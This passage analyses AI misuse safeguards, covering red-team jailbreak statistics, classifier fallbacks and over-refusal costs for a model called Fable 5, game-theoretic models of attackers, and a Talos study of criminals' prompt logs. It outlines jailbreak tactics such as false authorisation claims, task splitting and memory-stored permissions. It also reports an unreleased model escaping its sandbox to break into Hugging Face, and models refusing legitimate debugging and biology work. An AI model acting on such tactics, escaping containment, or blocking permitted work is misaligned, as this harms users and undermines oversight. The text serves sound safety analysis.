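It is harder to tell whether the final system is also more robust. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If the two systems were equally robust, the final system would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities by chance about 15% of the time. Its true rate could be anything from less than 1% of the older system's to 1.8 times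 as high. If red-teamers had found only one vulnerability in about 356,000 attempts, Anthropic could have ruled out equal robustness at the usual 95% level.

The three newer systems all read replies in context, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If reading replies in context made no difference, a result at least this good would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading in context helps, but not that the final design in particular does. The comparison is also imperfect because the guarded model and some of the questions and prizes differed between tests. One person's attempts also tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated here.

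Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the rebuilt older system, after 27 hours on average, and none against the final system in about 1,700 hours of work. This also suggests that the second generation protects at least about as well as the first, while using a small fraction of the computing. Its refusals have very little effect on ordinary users. Even if every flagged query was legitimate and every block made an answer worthless, average helpfulness would fall by only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

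### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also use a probe followed by a classifier, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company wanted them to catch a much wider range of requests, and in the suspicion-score model, it set a very low threshold.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks those that mainly help criminals, such as requests to write ransomware, and those it calls high-risk dual use, which include penetration testing, where a company hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. It also blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, even though it does not find them very worrying. These blocks make up most of the safety margin. The fourth group is benign requests, including debugging, log analysis and responding to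 a break-in, and any block there is a mistake.

A penetration tester with a signed contract therefore loses access by design, and a more accurate classifier of the same categories would not restore it. That loss still reduces helpfulness. The blocking was even broader in biology. Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Anthropic got strong protection in return, at least against the attackers who tried. At launch, it reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreaks.

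Complaints came quickly. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a blocked request for a security audit and cites a test by the news site The Register, whose headline reported a block at "hello!". These reports show that absurd blocks happened, but not how often, because people who got normal answers had no reason to write about them.

### One bypass and the classifier that followed

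On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass revealed no special ability, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

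Mercor, a company that runs tests of professional work, scored Fable 5 in June and again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell roughly 10 points to 54.8%. The score fell from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software, and from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involve finding a fault from the records of running software. Opus 4.8, the model Fable 5 falls back to, scores 45.3% on the whole test, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead over it.

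Any other change that Anthropic made in those weeks would also affect the scores. But a new classifier that interferes with debugging would produce this pattern, and the model's results barely changed on a separate test of professional services work, where it solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before. Anthropic lists debugging and log analysis as benign uses, so software engineers seem to have lost a good deal of help with work that the company never meant to block.

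By Anthropic's account, the new classifier made Fable less helpful to users in order to block a technique that gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. But keeping the June safeguards may not have been an option. The government lifted the controls the day Anthropic announced the classifier. For more than two weeks before that, nobody outside the company could use Fable, so even the stricter version gave users more than they had.

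### Why the same safeguards give such different scores

An evaluator scoring Fable 5 has to decide how to treat flagged requests. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers them. Developers who connect their software directly to the model get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, depends heavily on how refusals are counted. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page by the independent evaluator Vals AI, gives a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the score falls to 55.56% if each refusal counts as a failure, which moves Fable from second place to 94th. The difference comes from about 75 questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly.

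On the Vals Index, which combines several tests of economically useful work, the same change in scoring lowers the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index evidently contains few science questions that trigger the safeguards. A chemistry teacher building a study tool would still have to take the refusals into account, even though someone choosing a model for office work could ignore them.

Both GPQA figures describe the guarded model, so the loss has to be measured against Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, which Anthropic reports at 94.1%. A user with the fallback loses about one point, which is within the margin of error, while a developer without it loses more than 38 points. The safeguards trigger equally often in both cases. The fallback removes almost all of the loss because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these questions. It would remove less on problems that only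 the stronger model can solve.

Estimates of how often the safeguards intervene also depend on the tasks. Anthropic's estimate was under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), another evaluator, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for software agents, the figure was about 35%.

In the agents' test, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over some or all of the work. The two groups contain different tasks, and the flagged ones may have been harder, so the 5-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the safeguards reduced performance. An evaluator would have to run Mythos 5 on the flagged tasks to measure that.

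Outside evaluators couldn't do this, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the classifiers would have little value anyway, because it would describe a model the public can't use. That is right for someone choosing a model, but it leaves unmeasured how much the classifiers reduce helpfulness.

Anthropic has published scores for both versions, though only from tests it ran itself. In the table, the two SWE-bench tests involve fixing real software, OSWorld involves operating a computer, and Terminal-Bench involves coding through typed commands. The last column shows how much of Mythos's lead over Opus disappears in Fable.

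| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | none |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 70% |

On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards sent 20.9% of Fable's attempts to Opus 4.8. If those attempts had been typical, Fable would have lost about a fifth of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos and Opus, or 1.1 points. It actually lost 3.7 points, equivalent to an average drop of about 18 percentage points in the success rate on the attempts that fell back. Perhaps the safeguards trigger mostly on tasks where the stronger model has the largest advantage, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task itself hurts performance. Chance could also explain a good part of the extra loss, because each version made only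 445 attempts.

As a very rough estimate for ordinary users, if 5% of sessions fall back to Opus and each loses 0.18 in helpfulness, average helpfulness drops by 0.009. This is about 18 times the upper limit on the loss from refusals by the second-generation classifiers on Sonnet 4.5. The true drop is probably smaller, because most everyday questions are easier than Terminal-Bench tasks and Opus answers many of them just as well.

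### Who still loses after the August update

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. It mainly helped people who ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological data analysis, measured how the safeguards affected professionals. On September 1 it published results from 10,552 attempts by the newly released Fable 5.1. The model refused every long task and nearly every task on the therapeutics and biosecurity tests. On one test it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. When it did answer, LatchBio's scientists found its reasoning better than Opus 5's, but it answered too few tasks to compare their scores reliably.

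Some of these refusals, such as those on how viruses escape immunity, fit Anthropic's aims. Others are harder to justify. Fable 5.1 often refused to assess how a patient's genetic variants affect the response to a drug, yet it never refused questions about zebrafish or mice. The refusal rate also depended on the software around the model. On one set of tasks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. The biologist's purpose was the same in both, so uncertainty about who is asking can't explain the difference.

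Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. Stopping partway can waste more time than refusing immediately, particularly when no fallback model takes over.

In security work, the costs are similarly concentrated. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two sets of scores, one counting every task that needed a fallback as a failure.

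| Test | With fallback | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on that test. Mercor's largest drop was in closely related work, so these engineers seem to have a persistent problem. Cybersecurity and biology safeguards also slightly affected legal research, which few people would expect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, across its own index, fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output. This share of output can't be compared directly with the 8% of tasks it recorded in June, because one long answer can contain as many tokens as dozens of short ones.

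Benchmarks don't measure some of what users lose. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to a weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back, and if the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. One mistaken flag can therefore affect many later answers but count as a single fallback.

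To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. It says that false alarms are less common in that category than in most others, but LatchBio's results suggest that this should not reassure biologists much.

### Later models and other companies

Anthropic's safeguards have tended to get stricter as its models have become more capable. Opus 5 does not send biology questions to another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology and has classifiers similar to Fable's. That may be why Opus 5.5 refused Quick's question about saponin, which Opus 5 had answered.

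Security professionals gained little from the cybersecurity improvements in Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in its system card that the model is somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. However, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5, although both use the same two-stage design.

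There is much less public evidence on OpenAI and Google. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Anthropic's researchers point out that its first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, instead of signs of a jailbreak. All biologists therefore go through the closer second check, and what they lose depends on how often that check is wrong. The coding agent that stopped overnight is a single case, so it can't show how often that happens.

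The tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in earlier sections don't show how often it wrongly refuses ordinary requests. The model's low jailbreak price might mean that Google has accepted more risk to avoid bothering users, or just that its safeguards work less well. Without flag rates from live traffic, like those Anthropic has published, outsiders can't rank the three companies by how much their safeguards hinder users.

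### The security professionals' complaint

Bianco (2026), who writes for the security group Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers. Bianco's example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, being tested without its usual guardrails, escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Bianco's account, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response.

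This is a second-hand report of one refusal, but it illustrates a weakness of averages. A request for help during a break-in may be one in a million, and an hour's delay then could do more harm than thousands of refusals on an ordinary day. Most organisations would also find it harder than Hugging Face did to set up another model quickly. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready, which is sensible whether or not one accepts his wider argument.

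If attackers can use open-weight models that don't refuse, safeguards on the leading models slow down only the people who obey the rules. This wider argument is persuasive for tasks that open models already do well, like those in the Amazon report, but less so for abilities that only the strongest models have. On ExploitBench, which divides the work of attacking a web browser's code into 16 steps, Mythos 5 achieved 10.4 steps on average and Opus 4.8 5.6. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at this test. An attacker forced to use a weaker model would lose substantial capability, and so does a defender who needs to know whether a vulnerability is exploitable. Anthropic offers verified security teams fewer restrictions on some models, which can help those that applied before an emergency.

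### Could misuse safeguards make a model misbehave?

The losses described so far come from help that users didn't get, but one commentator has suggested a different kind of harm. In November 2026, simeon_c (2026) argued in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that* that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse makes it "paranoid" about anything close to the forbidden subjects, and that it might then start to work against honest users on those subjects. No human could withstand such relentless manipulation, simeon_c reasoned, so we should expect a mind that can to be strange in other ways.

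The evidence is one incident, in which an AI agent defied simeon_c's cofounder. The essay contains no measurements, and a single case can't separate the effect of misuse training from that of the task, the instructions or the rest of the model's training. The comparison with human trauma is only an analogy. The idea is still a hypothesis, and its author asks for experiments to test it.

The most practical proposal is to write prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated, and measure how often a model acts against its user on each. If the hypothesis is right, that rate should rise steeply near cybersecurity. A rise alone would not prove the hypothesis, because tasks that involve breaking into systems may lead any model to take drastic actions. A second proposed experiment would help with this problem by varying the safety training and the outside classifiers separately.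 Simeon_c expects training to do more damage but suspects classifiers contribute too, because an agent might learn to fear anything that could shut it down.

The published scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can't show whether safety training made the model worse, because the two share the same weights and both scores would include any damage. The gap between the scores reflects only the safeguards that Anthropic lifted for Mythos, not the effects of hardening the weights. According to Anthropic's system card, the company gives some outside evaluators versions without the safety training, which they use to look for dangerous abilities. These evaluators could also send ordinary requests to versions with and without the training and compare the answers.

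## Whether attackers can be modelled as types with known probabilities

A developer deciding how strict to make its safeguards has to weigh the loss to ordinary users against the harm attackers would otherwise do. To do this, it needs a rough idea of how many attackers there are, what they want and how skilled they are. Since the 1960s, game theorists have handled such uncertainty by assigning probabilities to different types of opponent. Their method gives a clear rule for when strict safeguards are worth it, but its result can change more than seventyfold if attackers can try again.

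### Games with hidden types

In the simplest games, all the players know what the others want. John Harsanyi studied what happens when they don't, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68). Each player then has to guess the others' aims, guess what they have guessed about his own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this by describing the game as follows:

1. Every player has a type, which contains all the private facts about that player, such as aims, skill and resources.
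2. Chance draws the types before play starts, using probabilities that everybody knows, called the common prior. Each player learns only his or her own type.
3. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for each type the player could have had.

The game is in equilibrium when no type of any player could do better on average by acting differently. A player of type *t* chooses the action *a* that maximises

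*Σₛ P(s | t) × u(a, b(s), t, s)*

where the sum covers every type *s* the opponent might have, *b(s)* is what an opponent of that type does, and *u* is the player's payoff. The probabilities *P(s | t)* come from the common prior.

In the venom example, the sender may be a student, a biologist or a poisoner. If the model gives full answers to anyone who writes like a biologist, the poisoner's best action is to write like one too.

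Security researchers usually add that the defender moves first. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, combined this with Harsanyi's types. Their defender chooses *x*, the probabilities of using each available defence, to maximise

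*Σₖ pₖ × D(x, aₖ(x))*

where *pₖ* is the probability of attacker type *k*, *aₖ(x)* is that type's best response to *x*, and *D* is the defender's payoff.

Suppose one patrol can guard only one of two airport terminals each day, and an attacker gains 2 from hitting terminal A unguarded or 1 from hitting terminal B unguarded. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and gains 1. If the patrol chooses at random each day, guarding A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, the attacker can expect to gain only 2/3 at either terminal, even knowing the odds. Los Angeles International Airport used the researchers' algorithm to schedule its checkpoints.

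An AI company also moves first, because attackers can study its safeguards once they are released. But a chatbot user whose request fails can usually send another, whereas police arrest an attacker they catch at an airport. If a safeguard worked at random, attackers would mostly learn to repeat their requests.

*Robust Game Theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) drops the assumption of a common prior. Players know only a set of possible payoffs, much like an uncertainty set in robust optimisation, and each chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff. Such a game always has an equilibrium if the players have finitely many actions and the set is bounded.

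### When strict safeguards are worth it

Suppose stricter safeguards make a system less helpful to 2% of its users, who lose 0.2 units each, where one unit is the value of a perfect answer. The average loss is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 units per user. One user in 100,000 is malicious, and the stricter safeguards cut that person's chance of success from 50% to 5%. If each success does *H* units of harm, strictness prevents an average of

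*0.00001 × (0.50 − 0.05) × H = 0.0000045H*

per user. This exceeds the loss of 0.004 when *H* is more than about 890. A working recipe for a weapon would do far more harm than 890 good answers could make up for, but a slightly better spam email might not. The calculation therefore supports strict safeguards for some subjects and loose ones for others.

The break-even harm also depends directly on the prior. It rises to about 8,900 if one user in a million is malicious and falls to 89 if one in 10,000 is. A developer who follows Aghassi and Bertsimas and knows only that the share lies in this range would plan for the worst case and use 89. This removes the need for a probability, but somebody still has to set the upper limit on the share of malicious users, and a high enough limit would justify blocking almost anything.

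### Attackers who try again

In the example, each attacker makes one attempt. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ under the loose safeguards and 1 − 0.95ⁿ under the strict ones.

| Attempts | Success, loose safeguards | Success, strict safeguards | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 890 |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 530 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1,100 |
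| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 5,200 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 68,000 |

The case for strict safeguards is stronger when attackers can retry a few times, because a few retries almost always defeat loose safeguards but only occasionally defeat strict ones. By 100 attempts, both nearly always fail, so the strict safeguards add almost no protection, though ordinary users still lose 0.004 units each under them.

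Account bans can restore the benefit. Suppose the developer closes an account after three failed attempts. An attacker then succeeds 14% of the time under the strict safeguards and 87.5% of the time under the loose ones, which lowers the break-even harm to about 550. If the strict safeguards also cause one extra mistaken ban per 10,000 users, and each banned user loses 10 units, the break-even harm rises to about 680, still far below 68,000.

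Bans work only if the attacker can't easily come back. Someone with ten accounts gets 30 attempts, and the break-even harm rises to about 1,900. Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude, according to the 2025 news article *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. It also asks some users for a government photo ID and a selfie. A spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* said this applies to a small number of cases where activity suggests fraud or abuse. These checks make a second account harder to open, but they don't stop someone who steals an account, and banning a stolen account punishes its real owner.

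### Are all attempts equally likely to work?

The jump to 68,000 also assumes that every attempt by every attacker has the same 5% chance of success. Suppose instead that the strict safeguards fail half the time on one harmful goal in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is still 5%, but after 100 attempts at each goal, attackers achieve only 10% of the goals. For a given average, equal chances are the worst case for the defender, unless attackers learn from their failures.

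Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how much goals differ. They ran three attack programs on 159 harmful requests against two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker makes *N* attempts and needs only one to work. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacks had succeeded on 72% to 100% of the requests, depending on the program, model and judge.

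The share of requests that still resist after many attempts is approximately

*K × N^(−α)*

where *K* and *α* are constants for each combination of attack, model and judge. This follows from assuming that the requests' individual success rates have a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After *N* attempts, most of the requests still standing are those with a success rate below roughly 1/*N*, and *α* describes how many such hard requests there are. If *α* = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share that resists. If every request had the same success rate, that share would fall much faster, by a fixed fraction with each attempt.

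This changes the break-even calculation substantially. Suppose attackers' success rates under the strict safeguards still average 5% but vary across goals, following a beta distribution with *α* = 0.1. After 100 attempts, attackers have achieved about 34% of their goals, compared with 99% under loose safeguards, where their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The break-even harm is then about 620, less than it was for a single attempt. Whether retries eliminate the benefit of strict safeguards therefore depends on whether some goals stay hard to achieve.

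A developer can estimate how often an attack will succeed over many attempts without running them all. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, was off by 12.04 points. The number of attempts tested can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a program that randomly altered letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. By the thousandth, the program had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained model on 75%.

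These are small or older models without Fable-style classifiers, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against the best-guarded systems. The programs also sampled each attempt independently, whereas a person can change approach after seeing a refusal.

### What criminals' own logs show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs and other files left by suspected criminals who used AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the person simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment they were targeting, or were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

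Other approaches took more planning. Some people split a project into pieces that looked harmless separately, and others stored a general claim of authorisation in the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session. None of these approaches resembles the elaborate disguises that adversarial training and red-teaming mostly target. If these logs are typical, a developer who hardens a model only against elaborate jailbreaks could make it less helpful and still miss most of its attackers.

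The logs probably aren't typical. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos found them because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Careful attackers are less likely to make that mistake and may also use more sophisticated methods. The sample covers coding tools, so we can't infer from it how someone seeking a biological weapon would behave. It also leaves out people who gave up after a refusal and built nothing of interest to researchers.

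This kind of bias can reverse a decision. Suppose nine attackers in ten are novices whose successes each do 100 units of harm, and the tenth is an expert whose success does 10,000. The average harm is 1,090, which is above the break-even of 890, so the strict safeguards are worth it. If experts are half as likely as novices to appear in the sample, they seem to make up about 5% of attackers. The estimated average falls to about 600, and the developer wrongly chooses the loose safeguards.

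The logs don't provide the prior either. Talos started from files that looked criminal, so the logs don't show how many honest users there are for each attacker, or how many of those honest users also say they have permission. The second number matters because penetration testers do have permission and good reason to mention it. If attackers and honest users claim permission equally often, the claim doesn't help the model tell them apart.

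Even less is known in biology. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This is good reason to think such attackers exist, but we can't tell from it whether they account for one user in a million or one in a billion.

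Talos's statement that safeguards "did not provide much protection" is also slightly stronger than its own cases support. Models refused to run an exploit against a live website, declined to build a form for stealing passwords, and asked several would-be bug hunters for proof of authorisation. But the same person could be refused in one conversation and get active help in the next. Talos says the problem wasn't specific to one model or platform, but its cases don't compare models of different strictness, so they can't show how much a stricter classifier would have helped.

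### People who change type

Harsanyi's players keep the same type throughout the game, but an authorised tester can later go beyond that authorisation. One operator in the Talos logs, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, is hard to fit into any type. Some of the evidence, such as test spreadsheets and a report carrying a security company's name, pointed to a real security consultancy. Yet the same person acknowledged that a shared server didn't belong to the target and later tested passwords against it.

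Treating an attacker's skill as fixed is just as hard. Talos judged that the operator of a bulk email system knew a lot about email but little about programming, and an AI tool did most of the programming. A "novice" type based on what people can do alone would underestimate what this person could do with a model. But Talos also found that the skill people already had largely determined how much they got out of AI. Novices produced limited tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built far more dangerous systems.

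The mathematics still works if a developer adds more types, but each new type needs its own prior and payoffs, and those estimates would rest on even fewer cases.

The type can also change when an attacker takes over an account. Axios reported that some attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised business accounts. A system that had correctly classified the account's owner as honest would then treat the attacker as honest too.

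### Conversations with many moves

A developer chooses its safeguards before an attack starts, but each message in a conversation may reveal something about the sender. A Bayesian model can handle this by updating the probabilities of the sender's type after every message, though updating cannot undo help already given.

One person in the Talos logs said he was testing protection for his home network and asked for a tool that could flood a server with traffic. The model built it before his requests showed that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people. The model then resisted repeatedly, and he struggled to get the tool improved, but he already had the basic version.

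Updating can also go in the wrong direction. When the bulk email operator asked about mailing people who had never signed up, the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He then said that the recipients were his own former users. The model accepted this and even explained away file names that were inconsistent with his claim. Public complaints about the site's unwanted invitations went back to 2009, so a search could have cast doubt on his story. The model treated an unsupported statement as strong evidence, which would be a failure of judgement under any prior.

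These cases favour checking for misuse throughout a conversation and remembering earlier warnings. They also show why this can make a system less helpful, since one misunderstood message from an honest user could lead it to treat every later message as suspect.

### Attackers who share methods or change models

The original calculation treats attackers as independent. If one in 100,000 of a system's ten million users is an attacker, there are 100 attackers. If each makes one attempt with a 5% chance of success, about five succeed. But suppose the first to succeed publishes the method, and it works for everyone. The probability that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 99.4%, and all of them can then use the method. For the defender, this is as bad as giving every attacker 100 attempts, and the break-even harm is again about 68,000.

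Bans don't help much here, since most of the attackers never fail. The developer has to find the shared method and block it quickly. If it blocks the method after ten people have used it, about ten attackers succeed instead of 100. This is a strong reason to pay outsiders to report jailbreaks and to monitor for the same method across many accounts.

Attackers also share finished software. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without human help by dividing the work among more than a dozen AI agents. Talos found little or no sign that models had resisted, and it expects such private packages to spread. One skilled developer can then determine how often many less skilled users succeed, so it would be a mistake to treat their success rates as independent.

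Attackers can also switch to a different model. A Spanish-speaking operator in the logs spent a long time trying to get a guarded model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept resisting, he moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent then copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users.

A blocked attacker who can switch to another model has what game theorists call an outside option. If he can do 80% as much harm with the other model, blocking him prevents only the remaining 20%, and the break-even harm rises from about 890 to about 4,400. If the other model is just as good for his purpose, the safeguards only delay him. Security professionals who complain about safeguards on tasks that open models already do well are in effect making this argument.

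Anthropic accepts part of it. It says it wants Fable 5 to block the discovery of software vulnerabilities only if other widely available models can't find them, and it considers allowing the rest beneficial. In practice, its safety margin also blocks the discovery of many vulnerabilities that those models can find.

### Verification as a way to separate types

The Bayesian model can't provide exact numbers, but it explains well why AI companies have started checking who their professional users are. Penetration testers and criminal hackers make much the same requests. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and it expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. Economists call this screening, where the side that lacks information offers people different terms depending on whether they can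 prove something about themselves.

Suppose one in 100 people who ask for penetration-testing help is malicious, and 90% of honest testers but only 1% of attackers can provide a certain document. About one in 8,900 people who provide it is then malicious, compared with one in 11 of those who don't. If strict safeguards leave each honest tester about 0.5 units worse off and cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 5%, they are worthwhile for the verified group only if a successful attack does more than about 9,900 units of harm. For everyone else, the threshold is about 12. Without screening, it would be 111 for the whole population.

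For any harm between 12 and 9,900, the best policy is then loose safeguards for verified testers and strict ones for everyone else. The developer doesn't need a precise prior for this, because the gap between the groups is wide. However, screening leaves the 10% of honest testers who lack the document in a group whose members are each about nine times as likely to be attackers as they seemed before screening.

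Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers in early December 2026, all covering Mythos 5.2 and several other models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
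| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some requests, including those for extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, stay off limits in every tier. This is consistent with the model, which implies a ban on work that helps attackers much more than honest users.

Higher access tiers require evidence that is harder to fake. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but lacks an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and a recent contract, report or client reference. Someone inventing a firm would need much longer to assemble this evidence than an established firm, which can do it in an afternoon. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly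 review each organisation.

Other conditions deal with types that change. Organisations with Red Team Access must use phishing-resistant login methods, company-controlled devices and background checks, which make it less likely that access ends up with someone else. According to an earlier version of the page, from October 2026, Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest applicant can therefore still fail to qualify.

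### What verification asks of honest users

The burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and it should be counted in the helpfulness cost. Anthropic's programme isn't open to users on the free plan. Individuals need a physical government ID, and Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out scans, photocopies and digital driving licences. An outside company, Persona, stores the ID and the selfie. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, and firms need separate approval for each service they provide to clients. Anthropic warns that classifiers may still block permitted work after approval.

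OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security testing. Approved users have to switch on the reduced refusals. On OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red users can get reduced refusals, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval can therefore choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with the standard safeguards.

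For individuals, Daybreak Blue requires a paid plan, an identity check and an approved physical security key. It isn't available in every region. If the identity check fails permanently, OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule or explain the decision. The company also found a fault in its verification process and removed the affected individuals' access. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them again.

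Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in August 2026 the company was still working with the US government to set up an access programme for them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by the time that model was released, researchers could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers more permissive safeguards for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

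The hospital biologist might well qualify for one of these programmes if the hospital applies. A student, a retired toxicologist or a scientist at an institution without a contract may have no way to join. Even a two-day review comes too late for a company in the middle of a break-in.

None of the programmes' pages gives the number of applicants, the share refused or how often verified users turn out to be malicious. These figures would show whether screening separates the types as well as it does in the example. If attackers could obtain the document 20% of the time instead of 1%, about one in 450 verified users would be malicious, and the break-even harm for that group would fall from 9,900 to about 500.

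### Estimating what a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

The harm from a success, *H*, is the other number nobody knows. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partner organisations, is an attempt to estimate something close to it. The scale rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators add up scores for four things:

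- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

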